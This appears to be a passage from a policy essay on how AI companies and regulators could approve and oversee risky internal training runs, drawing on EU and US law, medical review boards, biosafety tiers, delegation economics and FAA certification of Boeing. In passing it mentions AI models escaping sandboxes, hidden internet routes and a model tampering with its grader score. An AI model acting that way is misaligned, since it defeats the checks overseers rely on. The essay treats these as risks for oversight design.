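The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) tells companies to assess risk throughout a model's life and to consider the other software and computing resources the model may use. A company that signs the code accepts duties during development, but the Act excludes research on models before they reach the market, so it is unclear how far the duties would apply to a model that a company only used internally.

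New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53. Companies must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires a state official to approve each project. California has also passed a law on independent AI audits.

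Congress could override some of these state laws. Representative Nate Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models based on their capabilities. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi cites a lawyer's favourable view of how the bill handles overriding state laws. Any effect on California's and New York's reporting rules would depend on the final wording. In September 2026, according to AI Central, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. Such a general duty wouldn't by itself establish how much evidence an official needed to stop a run.

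The AI Act partly sets such a standard. The Commission can ask a company for stronger protections if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can ask the company to withdraw a model from the market. These powers suit a model on sale better than an experiment that may be over in a week.

A simple calculation shows why the standard for a temporary stop should depend on what is at stake. If stopping the run would prevent the harm, an official should stop it when

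probability of harm > cost of stopping / cost of harm

If a pause would cost $20 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, the official should order it when the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. If the law required harm to be more likely than not, she would have to let the run continue at a probability of 30 per cent, despite an expected loss of $300 million. In practice, she may have no reliable estimate of the probability, and the company will usually know more about the costs than she does. A law could let her order a short pause on limited evidence, but require published findings and an independent review to extend it. The company would have a strong reason to share what it knew before the pause ran out.

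## What have review boards in medicine and biology shown?

For decades, a committee at the researcher's own hospital or university usually approved medical studies in the United States. Since 2018, US rules have moved much of this work to central boards, so medicine is the best place to see what happens when approval moves from local reviewers to a distant one. Central boards seem to save time on large trials, but hardly anyone has measured whether they make participants safer.

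### How a review board approves a study

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before the research starts. The first federal requirements for these committees date from the 1960s. IRBs take their principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies, turned those principles into requirements.

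*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers submit the exact steps participants will follow and any materials they will see. The board can approve the study, return it with comments or, rarely, reject it. Researchers can't collect data until they have approval. If they change the design, they have to amend the protocol (the study's written plan). Approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years. Low-risk studies may be exempt or get a faster "expedited" review, while riskier ones go to a meeting of the full board.

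The boards consider a narrow set of harms. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board would ask whether an experimental AI tutor might harm the pupils who test it, but not whether the tutor might later put teachers out of work.

Much AI research never reaches a review board, because it studies algorithms rather than people. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read the papers from two large AI conferences held between 2021 and 2023. About 9 per cent of the papers used new data collected from people, and only about a quarter of those mentioned independent ethical review. Some of the other studies may have been reviewed without the paper mentioning it.

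### Local boards often disagreed

A study at 40 hospitals could once need 40 separate approvals. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval for one observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted it, while 31 required full review, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days and ranged from 52 to 798 days.

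Local circumstances are unlikely to explain such differences. A study can be riskier in one clinic than another, but these clinics belonged to one organisation and were reviewing the same low-risk study. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on those changes.

Smaller studies have found both inconsistent and consistent decisions across boards. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a project in which researchers visited five hospitals to observe heart surgery and interview staff. One board found the project exempt, while another required full committee review and verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took six weeks to six months. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 sites approved the same project without changing the protocol or the consent form. Thirteen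 of them had reviewed it independently. Their decisions were consistent, but the later reviews may have added little.

All three projects studied how hospitals and clinics work. They say less about how far boards disagree over a dangerous drug.

### The move to a single board

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set up a central board in 2001 for its large, late-stage cancer trials. *Meeting the Challenge* (Massett, Hampp and colleagues, 2018) describes a later NIH policy, effective January 25, 2018, that required a single board for every NIH-funded protocol carried out at more than one US site. The revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded multi-site research from January 20, 2020 (*Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*). The Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar rule in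 2022.

The best-known evidence on speed comes from *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2009), which compared research sites that used the NCI's central board with sites that did not. Trials started just over a month sooner on average with the central board, according to NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009). A Technology Networks article with the same title adds that each initial review cost the sites $717 less, with about half of the saving in research staff's time and the rest in the local board's.

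NCI still paid a net $55,000 a month for the programme. At a saving of $717 a review, about 77 more initial reviews a month would have covered this, provided the central board's own costs didn't rise. The calculation leaves out any benefit to patients from getting a treatment sooner. Wagner's comparison was also observational, and sites that joined the central board may already have been better organised. If so, less of the difference between sites was due to the board.

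A single board can be slower for simple studies. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, a report on a 2023 workshop, points out that most institutions approve studies eligible for expedited review in under two weeks. Arranging for several institutions to rely on one board can take more effort than getting each one's approval. Participants also wanted exceptions for projects whose sites do different things, such as when one site gives patients a drug and another only takes scans. They objected that the rules barely distinguish between studies by risk.

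Some of that effort goes into reliance agreements, in which an institution accepts another's board and the two divide the responsibilities. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the central board of StrokeNet, a US network for stroke trials. The first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days to complete the agreement. When the network renewed its agreements in 2022 and 2023, sites took more than 100 days on average, although many had already signed a national standard version. Linke and colleagues attribute the delay to out-of-date contact details and the lack of an urgent deadline.

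StrokeNet's board also ran short of capacity. It belongs to the University of Cincinnati, a public university that can struggle to hire staff quickly when the workload rises. In 2020 the network decided to bring in an independent board, which now oversees four of the main studies. An AI company that sent every project to one committee would need similar backup capacity, or delays would grow as in the earlier queue example.

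Institutions also hesitated because of liability. Relias Media's *NCI's Central IRB saves time, money* reports that this was university research leaders' biggest worry, because it was unclear who would be responsible if a study approved elsewhere went wrong.

### How local knowledge reaches the central board

A board in Cincinnati doesn't know the patients, staff or state law at a hospital in another state. Researchers call this "local context", and sites usually supply it on a form. StrokeNet revised its forms because the sites' answers often needed follow-up. Some questions now have tick boxes instead of free text, which Linke and colleagues say makes the answers more accurate and complete. Tick boxes also limit sites to the answers the form's designer thought of.

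Besides using forms, StrokeNet has its full board review the main protocol of a riskier trial once, and each site then needs its own approval, usually through expedited review. The hospitals keep some duties, including managing the financial conflicts of most of their own investigators. In *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022) draw similar lessons from another network, which had used single boards for more than 70 studies. They recommend collecting local context in a standard way and keeping the board's job separate from the institution's.

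In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 experts to find out how well such review works. The survey ran in three rounds between October 2023 and May 2024, and the experts saw a summary of the group's answers after each of the first two. Twenty experts took part in the second round, which asked whether current procedures adequately considered four types of local information.

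| Local information | Experts who thought current procedures were adequate |
|---|---|
| State and local laws | 16 of 20 |
| The institution | 14 of 20 |
| The investigator and research team | 12 of 20 |
| The participants and local population | 9 of 20 |

The experts had most confidence in the information that is easiest to look up, and least in knowledge of the participants. Yet 18 of the 20 agreed that local review should protect local participants. A few said that participants' needs rarely differ between sites, so asking each site about them could duplicate work. These are opinions, several from people who run review systems, not measurements of what boards missed. They fit the earlier argument that settings and written rules are easier to convey to a central reviewer than a sense of the particular case.

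### Is anyone safer?

The figures on cost, delay and paperwork don't measure injuries to participants. Morain and colleagues conclude that single boards may shorten approval somewhat, but that their effect on protection is less clear. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites findings that duplicate reviews may make studies less likely to meet ethical standards. Together with Green's twelve clinics, these findings give reason to doubt that more local reviews improve safety, but they don't show that one central review is safer.

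Better evidence would be hard to get because serious, preventable injuries are presumably rare. Suppose they affect one participant in 1,000 under one system and two in 1,000 under the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs

people in each group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two injury rates. The answer is about 23,500 people under each system. The real number would be higher, because people in the same trial face the same drug and the same mistakes.

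Experts also disagree about what the boards are mainly for. Ten members of Morain's panel chose compliance with laws and policies as the most important goal of local review, nine chose protecting participants, and one chose checking that the study was feasible. A board could be very good at ensuring compliance and still do little to protect participants.

In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that some researchers now treat prior approval as a box-ticking exercise, and that reviewers should also look back at studies afterwards. Boards could then compare the risks they had worried about with what happened, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

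### How biology sorts its experiments

Research with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, relies much less on case-by-case central approval. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some of these experiments, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines. Institutions that receive NIH money for this work must follow the guidelines and have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the work locally. The 2024 version sorts experiments roughly as follows.

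| What the researcher needs | Typical example |
|---|---|
| Nothing further: the work is exempt | Much routine gene cloning in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| To notify the local committee when the work starts | Creating a modified mouse that needs only basic containment |
| The local committee's approval first | Adding genes to a microbe that causes human disease |
| Approval from the local committee and an NIH office | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum |
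| Approval from the local committee and the NIH director | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it, when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally |

The central body reviews only the few most dangerous cases. This works because researchers can usually classify an experiment from facts that need little interpretation, such as the organism, the gene and the quantity involved. But they normally make the first classification themselves, so a dangerous experiment that they wrongly consider exempt may never reach a reviewer.

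The original rules were much stricter, banning some experiments and requiring heavy containment for others. NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and exempted large classes of routine work. In 2019 it also stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials, which drug regulators and local committees already reviewed. But the 2024 version of the rules added requirements for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and since June 2025 NIH has expected committees to publish the minutes of their meetings.

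A rule that requires local approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer knows the laboratory, because an outside firm may run the committee. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that outside firms ran 35 per cent of registered biosafety committees in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2021. Later-stage gene therapy trials needed more patients, so they spread to small clinics that had no committee and hired a firm to run one. Commercial IRBs had grown in the same way in the 1980s and 1990s.

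### Stanford's review of AI research

Stanford University has tried something closer to central approval of AI research. Since 2020, researchers who win grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. The review covers the harms to society that an IRB leaves out.

Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on what could go wrong and what they will do about it. At least two academics read it, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and either passes a project or asks its team to respond. It can recommend against funding, though the funder makes the final decision.

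In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It required responses from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, found that for 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists had raised a risk missing from the researchers' own statement.

One of the large projects planned an AI tutor that would try to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel noticed that the system might do this by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most at risk of dropping out. The reviewers spotted this without seeing any code. They needed only a description of the goal and some experience of how such goals go wrong, which is good evidence that a distant reviewer can help.

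Another team wanted to detect stress at work. The panel asked for specific protections against employers using the technology for surveillance. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy features in every paper it published, and the panel accepted that. The promise requires little of the team and doesn't stop an employer from building a version without the features.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37 per cent of those whose projects had passed at once would do so only if they had to. Fifty-eight per cent thought the review had influenced their project's design, but in interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change. One of the four had reorganised the research around privacy. Another interviewee said the panel's points came too late because the team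 had already collected its data, and a third called the last round of questions "busy work".

The results rely on what researchers said about themselves. The study had no comparison group and no record of what they thought beforehand. A third of the projects didn't reply, and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of the review. The study didn't measure whether the projects did less harm. One researcher also questioned how much power the panel should have when it would face no consequences if a project it approved went wrong.

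By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent, and software and hardware errors in 34 per cent. The list of common risks doesn't include agents escaping a sandbox. That is understandable for university projects, but it means the panel's record provides little evidence about that danger. The 2025 call for small grants still required a one-page statement (Stanford HAI, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*).

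One case suggests why researchers might report risks in their own work. A team planning to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use its tool to design poisons. It consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back to the panel for more help. The panel tries to coach researchers, and those it turns down can seek funding elsewhere. Researchers at a company would have more reason to keep quiet about such risks if a committee there could end their project.

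Asking researchers to list the risks of their projects doesn't always work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. They later said they had lacked guidance. The paper also describes how the AI conference NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020 and rejected four, but this review came after the research was done.

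### What carries over to AI research

A single medical board saved time by replacing many reviews of the same protocol. An experiment inside an AI company normally has one team and may have had no outside review, so a central committee would add a step. Outside regulators would be more likely to save time. If California, New York and the European Union all wanted to assess the same model, they could rely on one technical examination and each add its own legal requirements. They would first have to settle who was responsible for a mistake, as the hospitals did.

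Medical boards also approve a plan that is supposed to stay the same. A change to the design requires an amendment, which is tolerable when a trial lasts for years. The fictional engineer who opened the grader's files for an afternoon would also have needed an amendment. The month that the NCI board saved is longer than many RL runs, so a review that is fast by medical standards could take longer than the experiment. StrokeNet's split between one full review of the common protocol and quicker approvals for each site is easier to copy in AI research, with a shared sandbox in place of the protocol.

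The greatest difference is who bears the risk. A patient in a trial can read about the dangers, refuse to join and complain if something goes wrong. StrokeNet's sites must report injuries and complaints to the central board, so the board can learn about problems after it approves a trial. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no reviewer to complain to. A board responsible only for participants would have had no one to protect in that test. Stanford's panel also considers harm to those who aren't participants, but it relies on researchers and reviewers to foresee that harm.

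Sorting work by risk is probably the practice that carries over best to AI research. A company could exempt jobs that can't run code, require notice for others, and reserve central approval for jobs that give the most capable models access to outside systems. Relaxing these categories over time, as biologists did, would be harder. NIH had years to learn about a laboratory strain that stayed much the same, but an AI company that exempted a class of jobs after a year of clean results would by then be running them with a different model.

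## When is it better to delegate the decision, and within what limits?

A company that sorts its research by risk still has to choose who approves each kind of job. Researchers know more about the work than a central committee does, but they may want it to go ahead when it shouldn't. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly with simple models of bosses and subordinates. In many of these models, the boss does best by letting the subordinate decide within a limit. Aviation regulators have delegated decisions to manufacturers for years, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous that can be.

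### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A safety committee may have the right to refuse any RL run. But if it knows much less than the researchers and broadly shares their goals, it will usually approve whatever they propose, because anything it chose instead might be worse. The researchers then have real authority over the runs, even though the committee has formal authority.

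In the model, the committee learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the researcher does so with probability *e*. An informed committee picks the option it prefers. An uninformed one approves the researcher's proposal, if she has one. Suppose *E* is 10 per cent and *e* is 90 per cent. Then

share the committee really decides = *E* = 10%

share the researcher really decides = (1 − *E*) × *e* = 81%

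In the other 9 per cent of cases, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

A busy committee has less real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that overload makes a superior less likely to be informed about any one proposal, and that urgency has a similar effect. In one version of their model, the superior can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and the product will soon be obsolete. The less time the product has left, the sooner she stops investigating and approves the proposal. AI companies now replace their best models within months, so a committee at one of them would be under strong pressure to cut its investigations short and approve.

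Giving the committee more time to investigate can also discourage the researcher from working out which option is best. Her reward for that work is proportional to 1 − *E*, because the work is wasted whenever the committee makes its own choice. If *E* rises from 10 to 50 per cent, her reward falls by almost half, and she will probably put in less effort. She may also tell the committee less, because when the two sides want different things, a subordinate who expects to be overruled is better off if his superior doesn't understand the options.

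Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. An AI company faces both situations. Nobody on the fictional team would dispute that the model should have no hidden route to the internet, so the company can check for one as often as it likes. But choosing a good grader takes initiative, and if a committee kept replacing the team's choice, the team might stop thinking hard about it.

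The case for approving what you don't understand also assumes, as Aghion and Tirole's basic model does, that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the superior than doing nothing. That assumption often fails in safety work. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would cause the superior a loss. If the subordinate has evidence that the superior can verify, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules out the harmful project, without needing to understand the remaining options. A safety case works in much the same way, and this is probably the best answer to the claim that an uninformed reviewer is useless. But the reviewer must be able to check the evidence, so a researcher's word that a run is safe would not be enough.

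### The standard model in numbers

The standard model of delegation builds on work by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who studied advice in 1982, and Bengt Holmström, who studied delegation in 1984. Suppose a company must decide how much freedom to give a model during an RL run, on a scale from 0 (a sealed sandbox) to 1 (wide access to tools and services). Each run has a safest level. With less freedom, the run reveals too little about how the model behaves, and with more, the model could do damage. Only the researcher knows the safest level. The committee knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

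The researcher would like a level that is higher than the safest one by *b*, because more freedom improves her results. The company's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the safest one. If the committee decides alone, it should choose 0.5, and the company's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the researcher decides freely, she always chooses a level that is *b* too high, so the loss is *b*².

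The committee could also ask for advice and then decide. Suppose *b* is 0.1. The researcher can't credibly name an exact level, because the committee would subtract 0.1 from whatever she said, and she would add 0.1 to compensate. But she can honestly say whether the safest level is above or below 0.3. The committee then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.65 if the level is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. If the safest level is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie when the level is higher or lower than 0.3. The average loss is 0.031. At *b* = 0.3, the committee learns nothing from a single message.

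Several rounds of discussion can do a little better, as can a neutral go-between. The best go-between sometimes gives a random recommendation, because the researcher is more willing to tell the truth when what she says is less closely tied to what the committee does. Still, *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that a committee free to ignore the advice loses at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3 on average.

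The last option is to let the researcher choose any level up to a cap of 1 − *b*. For values of *b* up to 0.5, the average loss is

loss with the cap = *b*² × (1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

The first term covers jobs whose safest level is below 1 − 2*b*. For these, the researcher gets the level she wants, which is *b* too high. The second term covers the other jobs, for which she chooses the cap.

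| Who decides | Average loss | With *b* = 0.1 | With *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee, knowing nothing | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The committee, after the best possible advice | At least *b*(1 − *b*)/3 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| The researcher, freely | *b*² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The researcher, up to a cap of 1 − *b* | *b*² − 4*b*³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

The cap works best because it restricts the researcher only when the safest level is high. With *b* = 0.1 the cap is 0.9, and she reaches it only if the safest level is 0.8 or more. The average of the numbers from 0.8 to 1 is 0.9, so in those cases the company gets the level that the committee would have chosen if it had known only that the safest level was at least 0.8. In all other cases the company uses the researcher's exact knowledge, with a small, constant bias. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other binding rule, including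 rules that involve chance, does better in this model.

With a cap, the researcher with *b* = 0.3 does much better than a committee that knows nothing, though without one she does worse. A company that considered only how she does without a cap might reasonably conclude that it can't trust her with the decision. Her knowledge stops being useful only when *b* reaches 0.5, because the best cap is then 0.5, which the committee would have chosen alone.

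Companies won't know *b* exactly, but the cap tolerates some error. If the committee assumes that *b* is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but *b* is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063. The correct cap would have given 0.054, and the best possible advice 0.070. If the committee instead sets a cap of 0.7 for a researcher whose *b* is only 0.1, the loss is 0.015. Free delegation would have been slightly better, but advice would have led to twice the loss.

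Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the centre's uncertainty. In this example, unrestricted delegation beats even the best possible advice whenever *b* is below 0.25. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the centre worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against central sign-off, which is a veto. A likely reason is that a researcher who fears refusal will design her proposal to get approved, so it will reveal less of what she knows. But the exception may apply to some AI research, because if a team gains from a run that could seriously harm outsiders, the conflict between them could well be extreme.

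### Where the model goes wrong

A cap works only if someone can tell whether the researcher has kept to it. If the committee can't see changes like the fictional engineer's temporary permission, a cap of 0.9 has no effect, and the loss goes back to *b*². A company should therefore prefer limits that software can enforce or check continuously.

Squared error also gives only a small penalty for slightly too much freedom, and the same penalty for an equal amount of excess caution. Suppose instead that an accident happens whenever the model gets over 0.05 more freedom than is safest. With *b* = 0.1, free delegation leads to an accident on every job, and the cap of 0.9, which is ideal under squared error, still leads to one on 85 per cent of jobs. A committee that knew nothing and always chose 0.5 would have accidents on 45 per cent. This almost reverses the ranking in the table. A cap of 0.2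 would reduce the accident rate to 15 per cent, but four jobs in five would get less freedom than was ideal. Limits can still be useful when the harm is catastrophic, but they have to be much tighter than in the standard model, and for some jobs the right limit is zero.

The researcher may not know the safest level either. When agents have written the code and run the pilot, she may have only the same test scores as the committee. If she knows nothing more, she will choose 0.5 + *b*, and the average loss is 1/12 + *b*². With *b* = 0.1 that comes to 0.093, which is worse than letting the committee decide. The case for delegation therefore depends on the researcher knowing more than the committee, and the use of agents may be reducing what she knows.

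A cap alone may also be the wrong kind of limit. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, change Holmström's model so that only a few situations are possible. The committee then does better if it also removes some middle options. Suppose the safest level is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and *b* is 0.3. Under a cap of 1, the researcher would choose 0.3 whenever 0 was safest, for an average loss of 0.045. If the committee allows only 0 and 1, she always picks the safest level, because when 0 is safest, the 0.3 she wants is closer to 0 than to 1.

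Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge who doesn't let a jury convict on a lesser charge as a compromise. An AI company could similarly offer a few approved sandboxes and refuse custom versions. A team that wanted slightly more access than the sealed sandbox provides would have to accept that sandbox or justify getting much more. Standard sandboxes would also be easier to inspect.

### A design for AI research

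Applying these economists' results to AI research involves some guesswork, because they were not writing about it. Their models directly support some of the five parts of the following design, while the others are inferences from the models and from the fictional team's problems.

| Part | Example from the fictional team | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission below set limits | The team starts and changes runs without asking, as long as the sandbox is sealed and the grader's files are read-only. | Holmström's cap, and the contingent delegation of Aghion and Tirole |
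| A named local approver who reports to the centre | Someone outside the team lets the engineer open the grader's files for a repair. | Both Aghion and Tirole and Dessein discuss intermediaries. The reporting line is an inference. |
| Referral upwards on listed triggers | The library's connection to the internet goes to the committee. | Aghion and Tirole favour intervention in important matters. The triggers are an inference. |
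| Expiry dates | The engineer's permission ends the same evening. | Inference |
| Power for anyone to stop work | The researcher pauses the run because of the oddly short attempts. | Inference. Aghion and Tirole give this power to the superior. |

Standing permission resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate can start without approval, and the superior can stop the work later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she does it only when carrying on would cause a greater one. In their model, this gives the subordinate more initiative than prior approval would and the superior more control than full delegation would.

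Delegating the decision suits work where any harm would build up slowly or the company could undo it. If a run teaches a model a bad habit, the company can go back to an earlier copy, but stopping a run after someone has stolen the weights does not undo the theft. In OpenAI's September incident, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A company should not give standing permission for any job that could cause irreversible harm before staff could stop it.

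Where the limits go depends partly on who else a decision affects. Aghion and Tirole note that firms usually let their divisions decide on manufacturing and purchasing, but keep decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, at head office. On the same principle, an AI research team could choose its own data, grader and training settings, while the centre would decide on internet access, the security of the weights, and services that several teams share. The centre would also need to limit totals, such as the computing power a team uses across all its runs. Otherwise a team could get around a limit on each run by splitting one large run into five small ones.

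The local approver handles exceptions that don't warrant a committee meeting. Aghion and Tirole suggest giving decisions to someone whose aims lie between the centre's and the subordinate's. The approver should understand the work well enough to ask about the grader, but her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on whether the run succeeds. If the team's own manager fills the role, the extra signature adds very little independence. Naming one person makes clear who is accountable for an exception and lets the centre compare her decisions with those of other approvers.

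A competent outsider may be a better approver than the team's leading expert. Anesi and Seidmann show that, with at least four possible situations and a moderate conflict of interest, the centre can do better by delegating to someone less expert than to an expert with the same bias. Roughly, someone who can't distinguish two neighbouring cases can't exploit the difference between them. The result holds only for some gaps in knowledge, so it doesn't justify appointing people who understand little.

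Referral keeps the committee's time for the cases that need it, and the benefit could be large if the committee is close to capacity. In the earlier queue example, decisions took an average of ten days when 9.9 requests arrived daily. If local approvers handled a fifth of those requests, 7.92 a day would remain and the average time would fall to about half a day. This assumes the remaining cases take no longer than average to review. They would probably be harder, so the improvement would be smaller.

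The triggers should be facts that software or an approver can recognise without much interpretation, as in the biosafety tiers. A new connection to an outside service is a good trigger. A trigger like "anything unusual" would leave the decision to the team's judgement, and the members of the fictional team didn't realise that their three facts were related. A list will still miss dangers nobody has thought of, which is one reason to let people stop a run that has set off no trigger.

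Expiry dates keep permissions from outlasting their purpose. The engineer's access to the grader should close automatically, because he is likely to forget about it once his repair works. Standing permissions could lapse after a few months, or sooner if the team switches to a more capable model. An expiry date that anyone can extend with one click would do little, but a demanding renewal process would recreate the approval queue. A sensible compromise is to renew routine permissions automatically if the settings haven't changed and no breach appears in the logs.

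Giving everyone the power to stop work is the least certain of the five. It would let a researcher act on a hunch she can't yet explain, without having to persuade a committee that might dismiss it. But false alarms cost money, and a rival team could misuse the power. The company could limit the damage by making the first pause short, such as one day, and requiring the local approver to review it. The approver would have to be able to extend the pause without proof that the run was dangerous. Researchers would also have to be confident that an honest mistake wouldn't harm their careers, or they wouldn't use the power.

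Delegating approval can go wrong in ways that a central committee might avoid. If 20 local approvers each allow a small exception, nobody may notice the combined effect, so the centre needs a record of every exception. Approvers who work alongside a team for years may come to see its problems as normal, as NASA's engineers did with eroding O-rings. Rotating approvers would help, though each new one would take time to learn the work.

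### How aircraft makers certify for the regulator

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, approved companies carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the regulator. The unit's members legally act for the FAA, although Boeing employs and pays them, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. Boeing's ordinary engineers give the unit data, its members judge whether the data meets the rules, and the FAA supervises and audits their work.

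The main reason to delegate is that Boeing has the expertise. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. These are rough figures from a secondary source, and most of Boeing's engineers don't certify anything. Even so, the FAA couldn't check every calculation behind a new airliner without becoming a very different organisation.

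Aircraft certification involves several separate decisions. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A production certificate confirms that a factory can repeatedly build aircraft to that design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Boeing's unit can do some of the work for each, but they require very different knowledge. To judge a new design, the unit's members have to imagine how the aircraft might fail, while to judge a finished aircraft they mostly compare it with the approved design.

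### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, crashed and killed a total of 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible didn't know how much it had changed. Roughly in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over the design, but Boeing had much of the real authority.

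The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. For example, Boeing didn't tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, a result he considered catastrophic. The committee also found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

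So the local approvers sometimes had knowledge that the centre lacked, but their position in the company made that knowledge harder to use. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected. Moving a decision to the centre helps only if the centre can resist the company better than the delegate could.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at the large aircraft makers and give them direct access to advisers on its own staff. The law penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and prevents the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has checked the company's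 assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last of these rules is the most useful for AI research, because it lets the company's staff do most of the detailed work once the regulator has examined the assumption that would be most dangerous if wrong. For an RL run, that might be that the sandbox has no other way out, or that a monitor would detect the model tampering with its score. The rules on staff resemble the arrangement in which a named approver reports to the centre, except that the centre must accept the person as well as the role.

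### How the FAA withdrew and restored Boeing's powers

The FAA also took back part of Boeing's authority over finished aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, it kept the power to certify every MAX built since the grounding. Boeing kept its wider ODA authority, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

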